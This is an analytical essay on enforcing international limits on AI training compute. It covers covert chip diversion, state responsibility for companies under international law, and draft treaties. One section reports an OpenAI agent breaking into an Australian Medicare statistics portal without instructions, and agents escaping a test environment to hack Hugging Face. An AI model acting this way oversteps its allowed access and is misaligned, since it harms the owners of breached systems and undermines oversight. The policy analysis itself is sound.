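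Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan's developers think they could trace 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that if China hid the other 1.5%, it would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage.

That is a much higher bar than breaking a cap. Comments on *Additional research for Plan A* quote the project's estimate that China, if it prepared well for a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of later detection. Those chips could finish the opening example's run in just over three weeks. The project still expects a covert effort to fall behind because the monitored companies in its scenario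 have more than a hundred times as much computing power. Some readers doubted this because the plan makes new research public, and a secret project could copy it. In its follow-up, the project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

According to a reader's quotation on the AI Futures Project's blog, the scenario gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough, and concludes that China would not find it worthwhile. The reader objected that China would gain from the deal even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. This is a good objection, because a government that had already decided to sign might think it had little to lose by also trying a covert project. The deterrent would then be the penalty for getting caught.

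A government that can blame a company might be caught once and still escape the full penalty, as the earlier probability model showed. This could weaken the argument in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* that a defender can combine many imperfect detection methods until cheating is no longer worth the risk, because that argument assumes that a cheater who needs secrecy fails as soon as one attempt is discovered. The AI Futures Project's estimates concern chips that a state diverts, and do not settle how much being able to blame a company would help.

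### A company or a secret state laboratory

A government that wanted to cheat could also use its own secret laboratory, but a company has an innocent reason to own chips, sign electricity contracts and hire from the small group of people who know how to train frontier models. A new state institute that did the same without selling anything would attract attention. If the training run succeeded, a company could also use the model in its products, whereas a state laboratory would have to explain where its new capability had come from.

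The company's ordinary business also means more people are watching it. Investors want to know where the money went, and customers may notice if the company has less computing power to sell them. Foreign employees can go home and talk about what they saw. A company may also use its knowledge of the breach to bargain with the government, as Krupp later did over prices. In a state laboratory, by contrast, the government can choose staff with security clearances, classify the budget and put the computers on a military site. Inspectors may never get in, as happened with the Soviet army's biological sites.

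Strict verification would remove much of a company's value as cover. Under Plan A, the chips of well-known AI companies would be the most closely watched in the world, so a cheating government would want chips that had never been registered. Neither a company nor a ministry would have an innocent explanation for holding those chips. The company could still supply researchers and methods.

Weak verification, by contrast, would make a company better cover. Daley points out that laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers would carry out much of any agreement, partly by keeping records of how they used their chips. If inspectors relied mainly on such records, the company hiding a run would also supply the evidence that there was none. So a company is probably the better cover for one large run under a loosely monitored cap, and a state laboratory for a project that has to stay secret for years.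 This judgement is tentative because neither the verification studies nor the 2026 proposals compare the two directly.

### The excuse that the AI acted alone

A company accused of a breach could now say that nobody in the company had decided to commit it, because an AI system had acted without instructions. An AI system has already hacked a website without being told to. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. It failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

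The Australian government disclosed in September that the agent had retrieved public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, so the company may not have known for almost eight weeks what its system had done. It told Australia four weeks later, on 10 September, by emailing an address that the agency responsible for Medicare uses for security tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email.

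Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. Public criticism focused on the delay, and there was little sign that Australian officials thought OpenAI had ordered the intrusion or that Washington was involved. As with Japan and Norway in 1987, there was no obvious motive. Chinese officials would probably be much less trusting if an American agent broke into one of their ministries.

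OpenAI also said that its models had autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, after an agent escaped its testing environment during an internal experiment (SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*). These incidents make the excuse more believable when another company uses it, whether or not it is true.

Blaming an AI agent for a breach of an AI limit would be most believable if the breach used little computing. An agent told to improve a model might start a forbidden experiment or copy another developer's system before anyone noticed. It would be far harder to believe that an agent had taken control of 350,000 chips for a hundred days, because other teams would want those chips back and somebody would have to pay for the electricity. Even if an agent had started such a run by itself, managers would have tolerated it by letting it continue.

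This excuse is also easier to check than most, because an agent normally leaves a record of its instructions and the steps it took. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing such records. A company telling the truth could show its records to investigators, who would need to compare them with copies held elsewhere in case the company had altered them. But the records might contain only a vague instruction, such as to get the best result by any available means, which would leave it unclear whether someone had wanted the agent to break the rules.

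Scher and Thiergart suggested that developers could design AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They thought this would probably be feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. If an agreement required such a design, a company that blamed its agent for a breach would have to explain whether the safeguard had failed or someone had removed it. In the Medicare case, the agent was running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI had chosen to run it without them.

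## Rules that make states answer for their companies

Even if investigators proved that someone at the company had removed the safeguard, the company's government would not necessarily have broken the agreement. Under general international law, a state answers for its own acts, not for those of private companies. If a treaty only barred governments from exceeding the cap, a government could admit that a company on its soil had exceeded it and still deny any breach. Negotiators can close this gap, as they largely did in the treaties on space and chemical weapons.

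### When a company's act counts as the state's

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law, which binds all states. A state commits a wrong only if an act is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The table shows how the main attribution rules apply to a developer like DeepSeek, in which a state fund holds and votes 0.39% of the shares.

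| Article | What an accuser would have to prove | Developer with a small state shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The developer is an organ of the state, national or local | No; it is a private company |
| 5 | The law gives it governmental powers, and it was using them | Almost certainly not; training a model is ordinary business |
| 8 | It acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Only with evidence about this training run |
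| 11 | The state later acknowledged the act and adopted it as its own | Only if the government openly claimed the run |

Even a company that the state owns outright counts as separate from the state, unless the company was using public powers or the state used its ownership to bring about the act. A tribunal that heard American claims against Iran after the 1979 revolution applied this rule to Iran's national oil company. It declined to hold the state responsible for the company's seizure of property because nobody had proved that the state directed the seizure. Likewise, a forbidden training run at China Telecom would not automatically be China's act, even if Beijing found it hard to disown politically.

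The law is stricter about officials. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even if they disobey orders. In 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible for two officers who had tried to extort money from a Frenchman, taken him to their barracks and shot him. The same rule would cover a colonel who used military authority to order a forbidden run without the leadership's knowledge.

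Article 11 gives governments a reason not to endorse a company's breach openly. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the seizure was not at first Iran's own act, though Iran had failed to protect the embassy. It became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. A government that called a company a criminal but quietly passed its forbidden model to the army would probably not have adopted the training run under Article 11.

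### How much control is enough

Most disputes about a deniable breach would depend on what "control" means in Article 8. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the UN's main court considered abuses by the contras, rebels whom the United States funded and supplied. It held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did. To make the United States responsible for the abuses, Nicaragua had to show that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place.

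An appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test in *Tadić* (1999). It asked whether Belgrade had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces, meaning that Belgrade helped plan and supervise their operations as well as paying and equipping them. Under this test, an accuser would not have to trace each crime to an order. But the chamber designed the test for organised armed groups, and for private individuals it still required specific instructions or public approval afterwards. It is unclear which standard would apply to a company, which has a hierarchy but is not an armed group.

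The International Court of Justice returned to the issue in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the 1995 Srebrenica genocide. According to its *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), Belgrade had supported the Bosnian Serb army financially and paid some of its officers. The judges nevertheless required proof of instructions or effective control for each operation, found none for the massacres, and decided by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not itself committed genocide.

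Vice-President Al-Khasawneh dissented, arguing that overall control should have been enough because the two sides shared an ethnicity and aims. He also thought the court should have sought the papers of Serbia's defence council. If Serbia refused to hand them over, he wrote, the court should have been more willing to draw conclusions from other evidence. His point about evidence applies to an AI breach, because the accused government would hold the best evidence about its own orders.

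A 0.39% stake would satisfy neither test. The fund could read DeepSeek's invoices, but that is not planning or supervising the company's work. A state director who helped set the research budget and received regular progress reports would be closer to overall control, but short of effective control unless the director took part in ordering the run. Under either test, the accuser has to find out what officials did inside the company, and a government planning a deniable breach would try hardest to hide that.

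### Public bodies at the World Trade Organization

The United States and China have spent years arguing in subsidy disputes over when a Chinese company counts as the state. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict subsidies from a government or "any public body". American officials treated state-owned Chinese firms that sold cheap steel and other materials as public bodies, mainly because the state owned most of their shares. If they were right, the United States could put extra duties on goods made with those materials.

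China challenged the duties, and in 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled largely in China's favour. It held that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority, and that majority ownership alone does not prove this. It noted that this reading fitted Article 5 of the Articles on State Responsibility. The United States did better on China's state-owned banks because it had evidence about what the banks did, including a law directing banks to lend in line with state industrial policy.

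The United States never accepted the ruling. In January 2020 it declared jointly with the European Union and Japan that an entity can be a public body without having governmental authority. By then the Appellate Body could no longer hear new appeals because the United States had blocked the appointment of its judges, so the question remains unsettled.

Negotiators of an AI limit would be wise to avoid the phrase "public body", or any other test based on ownership. China would resist a broad definition for the reasons it gave at the WTO. The United States might later regret one, now that it owns about a tenth of Intel and has discussed taking shares in AI laboratories.

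### What a government ought to have known

A state can be responsible for failing to stop a company even if the company's act is not attributable to the state. The standard is due diligence, which means taking the precautions that a government could reasonably take in the circumstances. In the Srebrenica judgment, for example, the judges found by twelve votes to three that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent genocide, although it had not ordered the killings.

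The International Court of Justice described this as an obligation of conduct, meaning that Serbia had to use all the means reasonably available to it but did not have to succeed. Serbia's leaders said they had been powerless, which the judges found hard to reconcile with their known influence over the Bosnian Serb army. Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbia could definitely have prevented the massacre, only that Serbia had the means to try and clearly did not use them. However, because Bosnia could not show that an attempt would have succeeded, the court awarded no compensation for this violation and just formally declared that Serbia had broken its duty.

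An older case deals with a state's claim of ignorance. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Albania denied knowing about the mines. In 1949 the court accepted that control of a territory does not by itself prove knowledge of what happens there. But because a foreign state can rarely get direct proof, the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. It concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, since Albania had kept a close watch on the channel and its lookouts would have seen anyone laying them.

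The same reasoning fits a data centre that draws 500 megawatts from a state-owned grid much better than it fits a run on 1,200 chips. A government that said it had known about the run but could not stop it would have to plead force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that made compliance materially impossible. Under Article 23 of the International Law Commission's text, that plea fails if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation, so it would probably not help a government that had never given its inspectors the power to enter a data centre.

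Relying on due diligence without writing it into the agreement would be risky. Under the duty in the Corfu case, a state must not knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states, and it is doubtful that a training run that has harmed nobody violates any such right. The duty to prevent genocide came from a treaty clause, and an AI limit would need a similar one.

### Satellites

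Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) goes much further than due diligence. States bear international responsibility for "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out, and they must authorise and continually supervise the private ones. The clause was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which already had a private communications satellite, Telstar, in orbit.

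In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the American regulator had refused permission because it feared that other operators could not track them reliably. The company later settled with the regulator for $900,000. For the United States, this was close to a pure involuntary breach, but Article VI still made it responsible for the satellites.

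China invoked Article VI in December 2021, when it told the UN that its space station had twice moved to avoid satellites belonging to SpaceX, a private American company. The United States disputed the facts, replying that the approaches had not been dangerous enough to require a warning. It did not deny responsibility for SpaceX's satellites, because Article VI had in effect ruled out that argument.

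However, the treaty does not define "national activities", and states could dispute whether a similar phrase in an AI agreement covered an American laboratory that trains a model in Abu Dhabi.

### Chemical plants and the Fourth Amendment

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, keeps the default law of attribution but adds duties. Under Article VII, each member must pass criminal laws that forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids states to do, and must apply those laws to its citizens abroad. Members also declare private plants that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors have made several thousand visits to industrial sites.

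Any member can also ask for a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection. But the accused state can limit the inspectors' access by covering equipment or shutting down computers. No member is publicly known to have asked for a challenge inspection, perhaps because each fears a failed accusation or an inspection in return.

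The difficulty for the United States was the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1978 that safety inspectors need a warrant to enter a business without the owner's consent, though they can get one without evidence of wrongdoing if they show that the visit follows a neutral plan. Negotiators added a provision to the convention that lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches, provided it gives as much access as it can and tries to answer the inspectors' concerns in other ways.

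Congress then wrote the two kinds of warrant into American law. If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause to suspect a violation. The main chemical industry association had helped work out the inspection rules and supported ratification, which made the arrangement easier to pass.

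Congress also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbade inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. These exceptions weakened the agreement, since other governments could claim them too. An AI agreement could use the same warrants without the presidential veto. Probable cause would be a harder problem. If China suspected an American laboratory because of an intercepted message, it would have to give Washington enough secret evidence to persuade an American judge.

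### Draft agreements that cover private developers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that covers private developers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as one example of what governments might sign. Article IV would forbid each state to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or to "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. That limit is a thousandth of the cap in the opening example. A state would have to report any training run above 10²² operations in advance, including private runs, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. A state that discovered an illegal run would have to report and halt it.

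The word "permit" leaves governments part of the old excuse, because they can argue that they did not permit what they did not know about. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is stricter. It requires each state to "prohibit and prevent" forbidden development within its borders. Read literally, that means a state must succeed in preventing it, though a court might require only best efforts, as the judges did with the duty to prevent genocide.

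The older draft also covers work spread across borders. Its notes give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second remotely operates chips in a third. All three states would have to prevent their part of any banned research. If a rule like this also applied to training, the United States and the United Arab Emirates could not each claim that the other was responsible.

The two drafts differ over who can order an inspection. In the book's version, a council of fifteen states decides by majority. Scher and colleagues start with a council of two, the United States and China, which approves challenge inspections and makes proactive decisions by consensus. This appears to let either government block an inspection of its own company, which would be a serious weakness.

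Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a joint project, modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat, with a monopoly in law or in practice on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at nearly all mental work). If the monopoly were set in law, no company would have an innocent reason to attempt an AGI training run, although a government could still hide one.

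### What each rule would do to a denial

The bluntest option is to copy the Outer Space Treaty and hold each state responsible for every breach by its companies. Ignorance would then be no defence, though the accuser would probably still consider it when choosing a penalty. But a government that found a breach before anyone else did would have to admit a treaty violation to report it, so officials would be tempted to close the laboratory quietly or to avoid looking for breaches. This would discourage the reports that are the best evidence of innocence. Promising much lighter treatment to states that report first would reduce the temptation, and without such a promise full responsibility might do more harm than good.

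Licensing, by contrast, creates a record. If large developers must declare their chips and planned training runs, a government can no longer plausibly claim that it had never heard of the laboratory. An honest government also benefits, because it can produce the false declaration that deceived it, much as Japan could point to what Toshiba Machine had told its trade ministry. But a licence also gives officials power over the company and a private channel to its managers, which would make it easier for them to order the kind of deniable breach that licensing is meant to prevent.

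When inspectors can enter private sites, they can test a state's denial, and a state that refuses them entry damages its own case. But access also lets rivals spy. Daley points out that an inspector checking whether a run stayed under the limit could learn how a laboratory organises its work and how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley wants monitoring that reveals whether a state has complied and as little else as possible, but admits that nobody has shown this can work against a determined state. The book's draft would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country and require access within 24 hours. Laboratories and armies would both object,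 and armies might have the stronger case where military computers share a building with commercial ones.

A fixed period to investigate and repair sets a date after which a state can no longer plead ignorance. In July 2020, the Chemical Weapons Convention's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind a series of attacks. Syria did not comply, and the convention's members suspended its voting rights in April 2021. Ninety days is far too long for a training run. Even in 30 days, the 350,000 chips in the opening example could do another 9 × 10²⁶ operations, almost as many as the cap allows. The run would have to stop as soon as the accuser gave notice, perhaps through an expanded version of the US-China incident channel, and the period would be only for the investigation. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies proposes 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and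 five days to explain. A guilty government could still use five days to copy the model and coach witnesses, so inspectors should arrive at the start of the period.

Graded penalties can make the denial matter less if each step depends on what the government does rather than what it knew. A state that halted the run and opened the site might face only extra monitoring, while one that refused would lose chips or trade. Daley suggests enhanced inspections or suspending market access, and wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach. This seems the most useful of the six options because the accuser does not have to establish what the government knew. But two great powers have no judge above them, so the accuser would decide whether the other side had done enough, and might be lenient for the sake of a trade deal. At the other extreme, a state might face the threat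 of force, which MIRI calls "verification at gunpoint". A mistake about who was responsible would then be extremely dangerous.

Protecting whistleblowers makes it easier for a company's staff to expose a false denial. The book's draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent staff from reporting violations, offer asylum to informants and their families, and treat retaliation as a breach in itself. An engineer's testimony could reveal who gave the order, which chip records and power bills cannot. But the more a state had to hide, the less reason it would have to honour these protections, and secrecy laws in China and the United States already deter such testimony. The draft also considers paying informants, but notes that governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their country. Asylum would help only people who could leave the country, so an agreement would also need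 to let inspectors interview staff abroad, with their families, before the accused government knew which of them had talked.
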